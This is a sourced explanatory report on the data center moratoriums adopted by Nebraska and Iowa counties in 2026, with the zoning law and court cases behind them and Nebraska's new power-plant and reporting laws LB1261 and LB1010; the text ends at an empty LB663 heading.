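# County data center moratoriums in Nebraska and Iowa in mid-2026

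## What counties had done by July 2026

At the start of July 2026, 11 of Nebraska's 93 counties had a moratorium on data centers. For a set period, officials in these counties would not accept, process or approve applications to build them, typically while they decided what rules data centers should follow. Three counties in northwest Iowa had also adopted moratoriums in June.

Nebraska Public Media asked all 93 Nebraska counties about their current and future data center rules and published the results on 2 July 2026 in *Data centers are eyeing Nebraska. Here's how counties are responding*. It found moratoriums in place in Butler, Box Butte, Custer, Dundy, Furnas, Hayes, Harlan, Johnson, Kearney, Otoe and Seward counties. Gage and Garfield counties were adopting one, and four more counties were considering one as a stopgap. Together, these 17 are a little under a fifth of the state's counties.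 Not every county replied, so the real total may have been higher.

On 3 July, Hayworth repeated the Nebraska numbers in *Growing number of county moratoriums on data centers in Nebraska, Iowa*, a report for Siouxland Public Media, a public radio station in Sioux City, Iowa. He added Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux counties as examples from Iowa but gave no statewide total, so the report doesn't show how many of Iowa's 99 counties had acted. He also noted that a South Dakota law on data centers, which among other things spells out local control, had taken effect on 1 July.

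Counties in other states also adopted pauses. In April, Champaign County, Illinois, adopted one of 12 months and Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, one of 18 months, and in May Huron County, Michigan, adopted one of three years (Bottar, *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, and local officials mostly wanted time to write standards rather than a permanent ban (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By 7 October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties nationwide had adopted pauses or outright bans (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*).

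### What a data center is and how much power it takes

A data center holds servers, storage devices and network equipment, along with the machinery that keeps them running. The computers use roughly half of the electricity, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Cooling typically takes another 40%, because the computers give off heat and become unreliable if they get too hot. Lighting, security and losses in the power equipment take the rest. Most centers also keep backup generators on site in case the grid fails.

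The largest data centers are called "hyperscale", a word with no agreed threshold. Lawson and colleagues apply it to centers with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor, which is less than a quarter of an acre. That minimum is small, since some of these buildings cover a million square feet or more. Other definitions use electric power instead.

Artificial intelligence is the main reason companies now want so many large data centers. Training AI models and answering questions from millions of users takes a lot of computing, so companies put thousands of specialized chips in one place. Data centers used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024. A Department of Energy study cited by Lawson and colleagues projects that this share will at least double by 2030, to between 9.5% and 15.3%. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly people will adopt AI or how efficient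 the hardware will become, and some analysts think such projections are too high.

Developers and utilities describe the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, which measure how fast it draws electricity at a given moment. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) equates a 100 MW center with roughly 80,000 American homes and a 1,000 MW center with 800,000. A 100 MW load running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. That is about 11 megawatt-hours for each of 80,000 homes, close to what an average American household uses in a year. Data centers rarely draw their full capacity every hour, so the comparison is roughly an upper limit.

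KXCV's *Nebraska counties weigh data centers as public power debate grows* (2026) reports, citing the International Energy Agency, that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households and that the largest under construction will use 20 times that. The larger figure is equivalent to two million households, more than Nebraska has.

### Why developers want rural land

Until recently, rural counties had little reason to think about data centers. Seets and Radde (2026) analyzed an industry database for the Pew Research Center in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. They found that 13% of the data centers operating in February 2026 were in rural areas. Of the more than 1,500 that developers had planned, 67% were rural, and 39% were in counties that had no data center. The Midwest had 655 operating and 419 planned, including 64 operating and 41 planned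 in Iowa. Nebraska had too few to rank among the top 15 states.

Some of those planned centers will never be built. Seets and Radde counted projects under construction together with "land banked" sites, which developers hold for later use. But even before construction starts, a developer buying farmland is enough to bring people to a county board meeting.

Data centers are moving to rural areas in large part because of electricity. They used to cluster near cities and network hubs, partly to reduce the delay in getting data to users. According to *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, the availability of power now matters more than that delay when companies choose a site. Most developers prefer to buy power from the local utility, and Lawson and colleagues point out that new power plants and transmission lines typically take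 several years longer to build than a data center. Developers in a hurry therefore look for places where the grid already has spare capacity.

Cheap land is the other attraction. Residents of Cass County, in eastern Nebraska, told Weissert and Bryan (2026), in *Polarized America united around one issue*, that farmland typically sells for about $10,000 an acre and that developers sometimes offer four times as much or more, which a farmer may find hard to turn down. At $40,000 an acre, 400 acres cost $16 million, a small expense compared with the $500 million data center project that Sangamon County, Illinois, approved in April. The area also has a widened highway to Omaha and Lincoln, and the Missouri River is close enough to supply water.

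Lori McKiernan of Sustainable Springfield, an Illinois nonprofit, told Bottar that developers go to communities that lack strong zoning. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science described county commissioners who tried to slow a proposal down, but the developer signed a deal with the county next door. These accounts don't establish that developers choose counties for their weak rules, since power and land could explain the same choices. But the accounts do explain why a county with an old zoning code might want to fix it before an application arrives.

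### Who decides what goes where

Land use decisions in the United States are mostly local. In a county, the elected county board makes them. Its members are called "supervisors" in some places and "commissioners" in others. A county-appointed planning commission studies proposals, holds hearings and advises the board. Inside a city, the city council makes the final decision.

On 16 June, the planning commission of Gage County, in southeast Nebraska, held a four-hour hearing and unanimously recommended an 18-month moratorium. The recommendation had no force until the county board voted on it. The board had not yet voted when Nebraska Public Media made its count, so Nebraska Public Media counted Gage as "in process" and not among the 11.

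A county's main tool is its zoning ordinance, a local law that divides land into districts and lists what owners may do in each. A farming district usually allows barns and grain bins without special permission. Many ordinances don't list data centers because counties weren't considering them when they wrote the rules.

A developer whose project does not fit the district usually seeks either rezoning or a conditional use permit, which some counties call a special use permit. In a rezoning, the county board moves the land from one category to another, such as from farming to industry. The new category applies no matter who owns the land, and it may allow other industrial uses as well. With a conditional use permit, the land stays in its category and the county allows one particular project, often with conditions on matters such as noise or traffic. Data center developers typically seek these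 permits, according to Nebraska Public Media.

In May, Madison County, Nebraska, set special permit requirements for data centers without imposing a moratorium, according to Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers*. A special permit suits a cautious county because it brings each project to a public hearing, but the system works well only if the county has decided what to require. If the code has no standards for cooling water or backup generators, the board has to come up with them while the applicant waits.

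County zoning generally governs unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city or village. Larimer County, Colorado, which in February extended its moratorium until 25 August 2026, tells residents that its zoning applies only outside incorporated cities and towns. When Brown County, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium on 17 November, its planning director likewise said that cities in the county would have to pass their own, according to The Journal's *One year data center moratorium established* (2026). A county moratorium can therefore leave a good deal of the county uncovered. When a city annexes land, control over its zoning also passes from the county to the city.

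Cities can want something quite different from the counties around them. Kearney, a Nebraska city of 33,000 people, has courted data centers for more than a decade and is set to get one of 368 MW, according to Gentry (2026), in *Kearney poised to go all in on data centers*. By the USAFacts conversion that is the electricity of some 294,000 homes. (The city is in Buffalo County. Kearney County, which has a moratorium, is its neighbor to the south.)

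Ten Nebraska counties have no zoning department or no planning commission, and only the cities and villages there regulate development.

A data center's effects also cross county lines. Stephanie Fortado, a board member in Champaign County, Illinois, worried at that county's moratorium hearing that a neighboring county could allow a data center on the border, where it would still affect Champaign's water and utility rates. Jonathan Coppess, who directs an agricultural policy program at the University of Illinois, told Bottar that "this isn't fair to put on a county board" and that the federal government should help. He has a point about county boards, since part-time officials in a farming county are judging projects that draw water and power from systems much larger than the county. But they are also the officials worried residents can most easily reach, and they were the ones who acted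 in the spring and summer of 2026.

### Timeline, February to September 2026

- **February:** A South Dakota Senate committee tables a bill for a statewide moratorium, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*.
- **May:** Otoe County, Nebraska, pauses new data centers for up to a year, as Flatwater Free Press reported.
- **16 June:** The planning commission in Gage County, Nebraska, recommends an 18-month moratorium.
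- **June:** Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux counties in Iowa adopt moratoriums.
- **1 July:** South Dakota's data center law takes effect.
- **11 August:** Cass County, Nebraska, adopts a 12-month moratorium, according to Adams (2026), in *Cass County Board of Commissioners unanimously vote for data center moratorium*.
- **By 19 August:** Nebraska's governor creates a data center task force, according to Hayworth (2026), in *Governor creates task force in Nebraska to process through data center issues*.
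- **25 August:** Emmet County, Iowa, adopts a one-year moratorium, according to Hayworth (2026), in *Growing Trend*.
- **Late August:** Lancaster County, Nebraska, considers a 12-month moratorium, according to Stanton (2026), in *Lancaster County Considers Data Center Moratorium*.
- **Mid-September:** Lancaster County opts for a task force instead, according to Adcox (2026), in *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium*.
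- **23 September:** Marshall County, Iowa, adopts a six-month moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution* (2026).

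## How a county moratorium works

Woodbury County, Iowa, which includes most of Sioux City, adopted its moratorium on 23 June 2026. The five supervisors approved it unanimously after seven people raised concerns about it at the meeting, according to the Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Minutes* (2026). The moratorium is a good example of how these pauses work because its text is short and at least one other county has since adopted nearly the same wording.

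### Resolution 14,064, clause by clause

The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Twelve (12) month Moratorium on the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications* begins with eight "whereas" clauses that give the board's reasons. Eight numbered sections then set out the rules.

The board cited chapters 331 and 335 of the Iowa Code as its authority. Chapter 331 covers the general powers of county governments, and chapter 335 covers county zoning. The board didn't cite a particular section or a court case on moratoriums.

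The main finding is that Woodbury County's zoning ordinance does not list data centers in its summary table of land uses. Without an entry, staff would have to fit a data center into a category written for another kind of building. The board found that approving projects while it filled this gap could undermine that work and leave the county with "incompatible land uses".

Section 1 stops the county from accepting, processing, considering or approving applications for data centers. It covers rezonings, conditional use permits, building permits, subdivisions (which split land into lots), site plans (which show what goes where on a property) and a catch-all category of "other development applications". Because the county won't accept applications, a developer can't file one now to get a place in line. The moratorium restricts only the county, so a developer can still buy land, pay for studies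 and negotiate with a utility.

Section 2 deliberately defines data centers broadly. The definition covers any facility used primarily to store, manage, process or transmit digital data in one place, or any facility whose principal use involves high-density servers, specialized cooling or similar equipment. There is no minimum size. The board named hyperscale centers, "enterprise" centers, which serve one company, and "colocation" centers, which rent space to many. The only real limits are the words "primarily" and "principal use", which should exclude an ordinary office with a server room.

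Section 3 limits the moratorium to unincorporated land. Section 4 sets a 12-month term, ending 23 June 2027, but the board can end or extend it at any time by passing another resolution. There is no limit on extensions, and the moratorium does not end automatically when the county adopts new rules.

Section 5 exempts data centers already in operation, along with routine maintenance and upgrades that don't expand them. It also exempts applications that had received "all required final approvals" before the resolution took effect. An application still under review on 23 June is not exempt, so the county would have to stop working on it.

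Section 6 requires staff to review the zoning ordinance, propose definitions and standards, bring drafts to the planning and zoning commission and the board, and consult the county attorney, but it sets no deadline. In a separate vote at the same meeting, the board told its Zoning Commission to recommend changes and allowed it to hold public sessions. By the end of August, the Woodbury County Zoning Commission (2026) had scheduled a town hall. The resolution's last two sections are standard provisions that keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part and make the resolution effective immediately.

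### Three developers on 1 July

Suppose three developers, Ann, Ben and Carla, have plans for data centers in Woodbury County on 1 July 2026, eight days after the vote.

Ann wants to build a data center on farmland outside any city and needs the county to rezone the land for industry. County staff must refuse her application, and the resolution includes no way to request an exception. If the board doesn't change the end date, she can apply in late June 2027, under whatever rules the county has by then.

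Ben also has land outside the cities, but he had his rezoning, site plan approval and building permit before 23 June, so he can build. If he had been missing only the building permit, the county would now refuse to issue it, however much he had already spent. He would then have to persuade a court that he had a legal right to finish.

Carla's site is inside a city, so the moratorium doesn't apply to her and she takes her plans to the city council. In a real case, the town of Salix annexed about 950 acres of farmland in the spring, and the county's ban doesn't apply to the town council's decisions about a proposed data center (Hayworth, 2026, *More NW Iowa counties joining Woodbury in placing moratoriums on data centers*). If Ann's farmland borders a city that is willing to annex it, she may not have to wait either.

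### How other counties designed their pauses

On 31 July, supervisors in Iowa County, in eastern Iowa, adopted almost the same list of frozen applications and the same definition of a data center, according to minutes of the Iowa County Board of Supervisors (2026). Other boards made different choices, including about size. Plymouth County's pause covers only "large-scale" data centers, along with industrial battery storage, according to KLEM's *Plymouth County supervisors approve one-year data center moratorium* (2026). A county that limits its pause this way has to set a size threshold.

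Loup County's *Resolution No. 2026-25* (2026), from central Nebraska, sets a threshold of 65 kilowatts. That is roughly the electricity used by 50 homes, so in practice the resolution would cover nearly any commercial data center. The copy on the county's website has no signatures or date of passage, so it doesn't show that the board adopted the measure. Its terms are easier on developers than Woodbury's. The county would finish processing, under the old rules, any complete application it had already accepted. The pause would end after 12 months or when permanent rules took effect, whichever came first. A developer could also ask for hardship relief, but would have to prove that the hardship was unusual and not self-inflicted, and that the project wouldn't strain the electric system or impose unreasonable costs on other customers.

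Some boards also paused projects in other industries. Sioux County included battery storage (Sioux County Radio, *Sioux County Places One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers, Battery Storage Projects*). Logan County, Nebraska, included wind, solar and cryptocurrency mining (Nebraska Public Media, *Twelfth Nebraska county temporarily bans data centers*, 2026). Cherry County, Nebraska, went furthest and paused conditional use permits in general (Wonnenberg, *How to prevent a data center?*, 2026). The county therefore doesn't have to define a data center, but the pause also delays landowners whose plans have nothing to do with computing.

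The board of Linn County, Iowa, had already written data center rules and created a special zoning district for large ones. On 1 July it voted 2–1 to stop taking applications to rezone land into that district, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved*.

| County | What the pause covers | Length | What else it freezes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodbury, Iowa | All applications for data centers of any size | 12 months; board can end or extend it | Nothing | Woodbury County Board of Supervisors |
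| Plymouth, Iowa | Permits for large data centers | To 16 June 2027; board can revoke or extend it | Industrial battery storage | KLEM |
| Sioux, Iowa | Data center projects | One year | Battery storage | Hayworth |
| Linn, Iowa | Rezoning into the large data center district | 18 months | Nothing | Corridor Business Journal |
| Otoe, Nebraska | Permits for new data centers | Up to a year | Nothing reported | Flatwater Free Press |
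| Logan, Nebraska | Data center development | 12 months | Wind, solar and cryptocurrency mining | Nebraska Public Media |
| Cherry, Nebraska | Conditional use permits | Six months | Other projects that need such a permit | Wonnenberg |
| Loup, Nebraska (unsigned text) | Data centers of 65 kilowatts or more | 12 months or until new rules take effect; board can extend it | Cryptocurrency mining of the same size | Loup County |

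### Are moratoriums legal in Iowa?

Woodbury's board stated in its resolution that temporary moratoriums are lawful and that counties throughout Iowa use them. *Iowa Moratoria* (2026), an inventory compiled in April, supports the claim about use. It lists 12 counties that had adopted or started to adopt pauses on data centers or cryptocurrency mining since September 2024. But neither common use nor the board's statement makes a moratorium lawful.

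The Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *Geisler v. City Council of Cedar Falls* (2009) provides better support. Michael Geisler wanted to build an eight-unit apartment complex. A city planner said his site plan met the basic requirements, but neighbors objected and the council rejected it in May 2005. In June the council imposed a six-month moratorium on multi-family housing in the area, and in December it banned such housing there. Geisler sued over both the denial and the moratorium.

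Geisler lost his challenge to the moratorium. The court held that a city is making policy when it pauses development while it considers new zoning, much as it is when it amends a zoning ordinance. Geisler had used a type of lawsuit called certiorari, which lets courts review decisions in which officials act somewhat like judges, but not policy decisions. The court said his remedy for a policy he disliked was to vote against the council at the next election.

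The ruling concerned a city, though, and cities zone under a different chapter of the Iowa Code from counties. The court also didn't decide whether a moratorium has to go through the full zoning procedure. Geisler argued that Cedar Falls had skipped steps that state law and its own ordinance required for zoning changes, but he raised this too late.

That leaves some doubt about pauses that a board adopts by resolution in a single meeting. Woodbury's minutes record public comments but no formal hearing. The Adams County Board of Supervisors (2026), in southwest Iowa, held a public hearing before it adopted a moratorium resolution in June. Franklin County published notice of a hearing and then passed an ordinance, which normally takes more than one reading. In August the Marshall County Board of Supervisors (2026) was considering a draft ordinance with a six-month term and a single extension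 of up to 60 days, but it approved a pause by resolution in September. A hearing takes a few weeks at most and removes an easy argument for a developer's lawyer, so holding one seems to be the better approach.

### When an Iowa developer can build anyway

A developer may escape a moratorium by showing a "vested right" to finish a project under the old rules. The Iowa Supreme Court made such rights hard to get in *Worthwhile Wind LLC v. Worth County Board of Supervisors*, decided in April 2026, two months before Woodbury's vote.

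Worthwhile Wind had spent three years planning up to 55 wind turbines in Worth County, in northern Iowa. It had signed leases with more than 100 landowners, spent about $2.8 million on preparation, posted $3.8 million in deposits to connect to the grid and laid two concrete slabs. Most of the county had no zoning, so the company didn't need a county permit there, and it never got one. After complaints about another wind farm, voters elected two new county supervisors. The board adopted a moratorium in April 2021 and strict turbine rules in June 2022.

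A trial judge ruled that the company could finish under the old law, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–1, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Iowa Supreme Court Decision*. Iowa courts normally apply the zoning law in force when an official or court makes the decision, even if the developer applied earlier. The majority held that a developer gains a vested right only by getting a permit, an approved plat (a map of building lots) or some other official permission, and then relying on it. It also held that no amount of private spending can substitute for that permission.

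Justice McDermott dissented, asking how the company could lose for lacking a permit that didn't exist. In 2017 the county had passed a resolution that welcomed another wind project and confirmed that it needed no county permits. McDermott pointed to older Iowa cases in which owners gained vested rights without building permits, including one who had spent only $8,126, and he put Worthwhile's total commitment at over $7 million. The majority answered that anyone who builds in an unzoned area knows that the county may zone it later. McDermott's fairness argument is strong, particularly given the county's invitation, but a data center developer in a zoned county has a weaker one because there is a permit to apply for.

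Ann's spending on land options, engineering and utility deposits therefore won't get her past the moratorium. Some states let a developer lock in the current rules by filing a complete application, but Iowa doesn't, so a pending application would have been of limited use to her. Rezoning alone probably wouldn't give Ben a vested right, since the court repeated that owners have no right to keep a particular zoning category. A valid building permit and construction under way might protect him even if he lacked some later approval and so didn't qualify for the resolution's exemption.

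### When a pause looks like bad faith

Iowa developers' other main argument is that officials acted in bad faith, in which case a court won't apply the new zoning rules. Bad faith requires both an illegal act and an improper purpose. An act can be illegal because it broke a statute, lacked evidence or was arbitrary. The purpose is improper if officials changed the rules to defeat a particular applicant. In an earlier case that the court discussed in *Geisler*, a company won after a Des Moines board misstated the facts, rejected a cell phone tower that met every requirement, and then changed the zoning to prohibit it.

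The legal risk is greatest when an application is already pending. The court sent Geisler's claim about his rejected site plan back to a lower court to consider bad faith. He lost there because Cedar Falls had been considering new rules for some time, according to Taylor in *District court sides with Cedar Falls on remand*, a post on an Iowa State University blog. Worthwhile lost partly because it had never filed an application for the county to delay. Woodbury's resolution would freeze a pending application, and a developer who had filed a complete one that met the existing rules would have a better case than Geisler or Worthwhile.

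A county's reaction to a known project is not enough to prove bad faith. Worth County's moratorium mentioned "a wind energy company" that had obtained rights from landowners. The court called this language suggestive but ruled for the county, which had negotiated with Worthwhile for a year and reviewed more than 1,000 pages of material before adopting its rules. According to Hayworth, Supervisor Matthew Ung of Woodbury County said that three counties were acting "in response to what one city did". A developer's lawyer might cite that remark as evidence of bad faith, but the resolution names no company and does not cover the Salix land.

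The rulings don't decide how long a moratorium can last. The court has heard cases on a six-month pause in Cedar Falls and one of nearly 15 months in Worth County, so a 12-month moratorium is within that range. Extensions could be harder to defend. Clayton County's pause began in February 2025 and, after an extension, runs to the end of 2026. The reason for a moratorium is that the county needs time to write rules, and that reason weakens if the county isn't writing any. Linn County may also have trouble, because its board had adopted detailed data center rules only months before it stopped taking applications. In *Worthwhile Wind* the court also mentioned constitutional claims, such as a taking of property without compensation, but that case didn't involve any.

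### Nebraska's rules are less settled

The Nebraska Legislature's *Temporary zoning regulations; procedure* (2009), since repealed, let counties that were still working on a development plan adopt temporary zoning rules by resolution, after a hearing and at least ten days' notice in a newspaper. It applied only to counties that had appointed a planning commission before 2000. The Legislature's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapters* lists that section as repealed in 2012.

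After repeal, counties can still adopt moratoriums, but they have to rely on their ordinary zoning power. Under Nebraska law, a county board can adopt or amend zoning regulations only after it has adopted a comprehensive development plan, which sets out how the county wants to grow, and has received specific recommendations from its planning commission.

The Nebraska Supreme Court has enforced the requirement for a plan. In *Deans v. West* (1973), it threw out a county's zoning rules because the board had adopted them before it had a plan. In 2000, it applied the same principle to Perkins County, where a company wanted to build a large hog facility. According to LexPlug's summary of *Enterprise Partners v. County of Perkins*, the court held that any county rule that legally controls land use counts as zoning and is invalid if the county has no plan.

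Neither case involved a moratorium. But a rule that stops owners from building data centers for a year controls how they use their land during that year, and the Perkins County test is broad. A county could argue that a pause only delays paperwork and doesn't regulate land, but it is safer to send a moratorium through the planning commission first, as Gage, Cass and Garfield counties did. The ten Nebraska counties without a zoning department or a planning commission would probably have to set up zoning before they could safely adopt a moratorium.

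Loup County's moratorium also cites the wrong statute as the source of the county's zoning power. It cites section 19-901, but chapter 19 of Nebraska's statutes covers cities and villages, and county zoning is in chapter 23. A judge might overlook the mistake if the county had followed the right procedure. The mistake suggests that someone adapted the text from a city's.

The main Nebraska case on vested rights is the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Whitehead Oil Co. v. City of Lincoln* (1990). As in Iowa, owners have no right to keep their current zoning, and a new rule can defeat an application that officials could lawfully have approved on the day they received it. The exception, worded differently from Iowa's, protects a developer who relied on the old zoning in good faith and either did substantial construction or incurred substantial construction-related expenses. The court's summary of this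 rule doesn't require a permit, so a developer who has spent heavily may have a somewhat better chance than in Iowa. A payment for a land option would still be hard to describe as a construction expense.

*Whitehead* is a warning to counties that might delay an application while they change their rules. An oil company applied to build a convenience store and gas station on land zoned for that use. Neighbors then asked Lincoln to rezone the land for offices. The city admitted that its planning commission had delayed the company's application so that the rezoning could be considered before a permit was issued. The council rezoned the land and denied the permit on the same day. A lower court ruled for the city without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling as it applied to the company. It held that new rules can't defeat an earlier application if officials acted in bad faith or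 adopted the rules arbitrarily to frustrate the applicant rather than to promote the general welfare.

A Nebraska county that freezes pending applications takes a similar risk. The county could avoid most of that risk by exempting complete applications, as Loup County's text does, but it might then have to approve a project under rules it considers inadequate. It could instead act before anyone applies. A state law passed in 2026 gives counties another reason to act early, because it sets a timetable for permit decisions once an application arrives.

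## Nebraska's state rules on power plants, permits and tax breaks

That timetable comes from LB663, one of three laws affecting data centers that the Nebraska Legislature passed in 2026. LB1261 concerns private power plants for the very largest electricity customers. LB1010 covers connections to the grid and requires data centers to file yearly reports. On 20 July, Governor Jim Pillen also issued an executive order on tax breaks. Only LB663 puts duties on county boards. The other measures apply to utilities, data center companies and state agencies, although they affect which projects are likely to come to a county.

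### How public power works

Public power districts with elected boards, city utilities and customer-owned cooperatives supply electricity to Nebraska's homes and businesses, and each has the exclusive right to serve retail customers in its area. Nebraska has no private utilities, which in most states sell much of the electricity at prices regulated by a state commission.

A private company can own a power plant in Nebraska, but it needs a contract with a public utility and can't sell electricity directly to the data center next door. If it tries, a court can order it to stop under a section of state law that the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) updated.

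Public power districts can also use eminent domain to take private property for public use if they pay for it. State law applies this power to nearly anything used to generate, transmit or distribute electricity. A company that spent billions of dollars on a power plant could therefore lose it to the local district, and that risk would worry the company's lenders. The Legislature had already exempted private wind and solar farms that meet certain requirements, but not private gas plants.

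### What LB1261 allows

LB1261 extends that protection to other kinds of plant, but only for a few very large projects. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1261* (2026) bars public utilities from using eminent domain to take a private power plant built for an industrial customer whose new load at a single site is more than 1,000 MW. The customer doesn't have to be a data center, though few other businesses need so much power. Senator Barry DeKay introduced the bill at Pillen's request, the Legislature passed it 33–16 on 10 April, and Pillen signed it four days later.

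By the USAFacts conversion, that is enough electricity for about 800,000 homes, or roughly every household in Nebraska. The largest data center in the Omaha area, Meta's in Sarpy County, uses about 160 MW, according to a February hearing transcript from the Nebraska Legislature (2026). Even the 368 MW center planned in the city of Kearney is far too small to qualify.

The protection comes with four sets of conditions:

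- **Location and approval.** The plant must be on or next to the customer's site and connect to the grid at what is electrically the same point. It also needs approval from the Nebraska Power Review Board, the state agency that reviews new power plants and transmission lines.
- **A contract with public power.** The plant's owner must sign a long-term agreement with the local utility and, in some cases, with the utility's wholesale supplier and the owner of the transmission lines. The agreement must keep the utility as the only retail seller, give it commercial benefits that it finds acceptable, forbid the customer to resell power, and waive eminent domain for as long as the contract lasts. The utility's governing board has to approve it.
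- **Costs.** The customer must pay every cost that its project causes any public utility in Nebraska, including grid upgrades and congestion fees, which are charges for using crowded transmission lines.
- **Use.** The plant can serve only that customer unless the utility agrees otherwise.

For example, a private company might build a gas plant beside a data center and sell the electricity to the local power district, which would resell it to the data center. A lease or a joint venture would also qualify. The parties have until 31 December 2031 to sign a contract, but they can build the plant later.

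According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1261* (2026), the original bill applied to customers with a "projected" load above 1,000 MW, but a committee deleted the word "projected." The customer's actual load now has to exceed the threshold. Developers usually build large data centers in stages, and the law has no deadline for reaching 1,000 MW. A plant that opens with the first building might not be protected yet, so its owner would want the contractual waiver in place early.

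LB1261 doesn't require anyone to build a power plant, although Pillen (2026) wrote in a column, *Data Center Development & Protecting Nebraska Resources*, that it "requires that entities create their own electricity" and lets them sell any excess to the grid. A data center of any size can still ask the local utility for service, and a private plant can sell power elsewhere only if the utility waives the usual restriction.

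LB1261 doesn't change county zoning either. Its limits on eminent domain apply to utilities, and both the data center and its power plant still need any permits the county requires.

### The arguments for and against LB1261

DeKay's main argument for LB1261 was that it would let private companies pay for new power plants. Public power usually covers a good part of the upfront cost of serving large customers, he said in Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska energy law touted by Gov. Pillen, state leaders as development boost*. If a utility builds a plant for a data center that closes or never opens, its other customers may have to pay for it. Under LB1261, the private owner takes most of that risk.

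He also had a more practical reason. He wrote in his statement of intent, published by the Nebraska Legislature, that demand from data centers had created a shortage of generators and other equipment, and that private companies might be able to get that equipment sooner. Senator Rita Sanders supported the bill because she expects hospitals and other users to need more electricity too. She told Nebraska Public Media that it would be good for the state if a large customer helped build the supply.

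The Omaha Public Power District, the Nebraska Public Power District and the Lincoln Electric System all testified for the bill, even though it limited the public utilities' powers. DeKay's one condition had been that the utilities be comfortable with the bill, and their lawyers helped write it. According to Flatwater Free Press, Tenaska, an Omaha energy developer with an interest in the result, also gave input on the bill, and its chief executive testified for it. The company has been buying land options in southeast Nebraska.

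The Nebraska Farmers Union, an electrical workers' group and the Nebraska Sierra Club testified against the bill. John Hansen, the Farmers Union's president, told KXCV that his group objected to public power losing its authority to acquire these plants. The contract rule addresses much of this objection, because a plant is protected only if the local utility signs an agreement waiving eminent domain. But a utility board might find it hard to refuse a very large customer, particularly with the governor in favor of the project.

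Senator Danielle Conrad of Lincoln filibustered the bill for hours, arguing that it created a new business model on a fast track for one large company. She and her colleagues proposed almost a dozen amendments. One would have required data centers to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. Others would have made companies disclose how much power and water they would use, where it would come from and how it might affect the state's economy, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Legislature advances bill paving the way for data centers*. The Legislature rejected the closed-loop amendment and others like it.

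State Senator Mike Jacobson later defended the rejections, writing that many of Conrad's ideas hadn't had a committee hearing, so senators had heard no testimony on them. That is a fair reason for caution about a dozen floor amendments at the end of a session, but a less convincing one for rejecting the cooling amendment. When asked about water, Sanders said that, as she understood it, most data centers already use closed loops. If so, the amendment would have cost most developers little, and Nebraska had more reason to adopt it if she was mistaken.

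The cost rule is the best part of the law, but it covers only what utilities spend. Counties and Nebraska's natural resources districts, the local bodies that manage groundwater, still handle problems such as low wells and generator noise. The cooling amendment failed, which left counties to write their own cooling standards as well.

### LB1010's rules for data centers below 1,000 MW

Most data centers will be too small for LB1261 to apply, so LB1010 matters more to them. LB1010 passed 49–0, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Nebraska Legislature Bill 1010*, and Pillen signed it on the same day as LB1261. Its Large Load Customer Regulation Act applies to any customer that asks for a new or larger connection that would bring its load at one site above 20 MW, about as much power as 16,000 homes use.

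Utilities must now set standards for connecting these customers. An applicant has to show that it controls the land, make financial commitments toward new power plants and lines, and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere that could lead it to withdraw. Developers often propose the same project to several utilities, and a utility that plans for every request may build more than it needs.

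The applicant also pays for the utility's study of its request. The fee is $1,000 per megawatt, with a minimum of $50,000, so the fee for a 368 MW center would be $368,000. The utility must finish the study within a year. In a grid emergency, the utility can make large customers cut their use or run on their backup generators.

LB1010's cost protection is weaker than LB1261's. It allows utilities to charge large customers rates that cover their full share of the system's costs, but doesn't require it. The utility also decides how much these customers must pay toward their own infrastructure upgrades, although the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Joins White House Roundtable to Highlight Ratepayer Protections* describes the law as requiring them to fund those upgrades. Residents who want a guarantee that a 300 MW project will cover its costs would have to get it from their power district's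 board, because the county doesn't set electric rates.

### What data centers have to report

LB1010 also requires the owner or operator of a data center to file a report by 30 September each year with the Department of Water, Energy, and Environment and a committee of the Legislature. It applies to centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more. Each report must include:

- the center's name, address and size, and the names of its developers and owners
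- its yearly electricity demand and water use
- the tax exemptions and state incentive payments it receives or expects
- its measures to save energy or reduce demand, and any commitments to use renewable power
- its expected service life

Before this law, Nebraska had no central source for most of these facts. The information should help counties decide what to require, since a board could compare a developer's promises with the water use of a similar center elsewhere in the state. But the reports cover existing data centers, so a county facing its first proposal would still have to ask the developer for figures. The reports also don't have to name companies that rent space in someone else's data center.

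The public may also have trouble seeing the reports. An earlier bill, the Nebraska Legislature's *LB1111* (2026), would have required the state to publish data center load reports to the extent the law allowed. LB1010 has no such requirement, although it makes utilities post the energy use of cryptocurrency mines online. Residents may be able to get the reports through a public records request.

Two other requirements in the law could matter more to neighbors. A data center's owner or operator must pay to decommission it and must sign a "community benefit agreement" with the communities it affects. Such agreements typically commit a company to local payments, jobs or services. *Data Center Community Organizing Tools*, by Bold Nebraska, an advocacy group that worked on LB1111, describes the law as also requiring a decommissioning plan. The final text doesn't require a plan or money set aside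 in advance, so the duty to pay may be of little use if the owner goes bankrupt.

The section on data centers also doesn't define an affected community, set a minimum benefit or list a penalty for failing to sign. A county could fill some of these gaps by requiring a decommissioning bond or a signed agreement as a condition of its permit.

### The LB663 deadline, step by step

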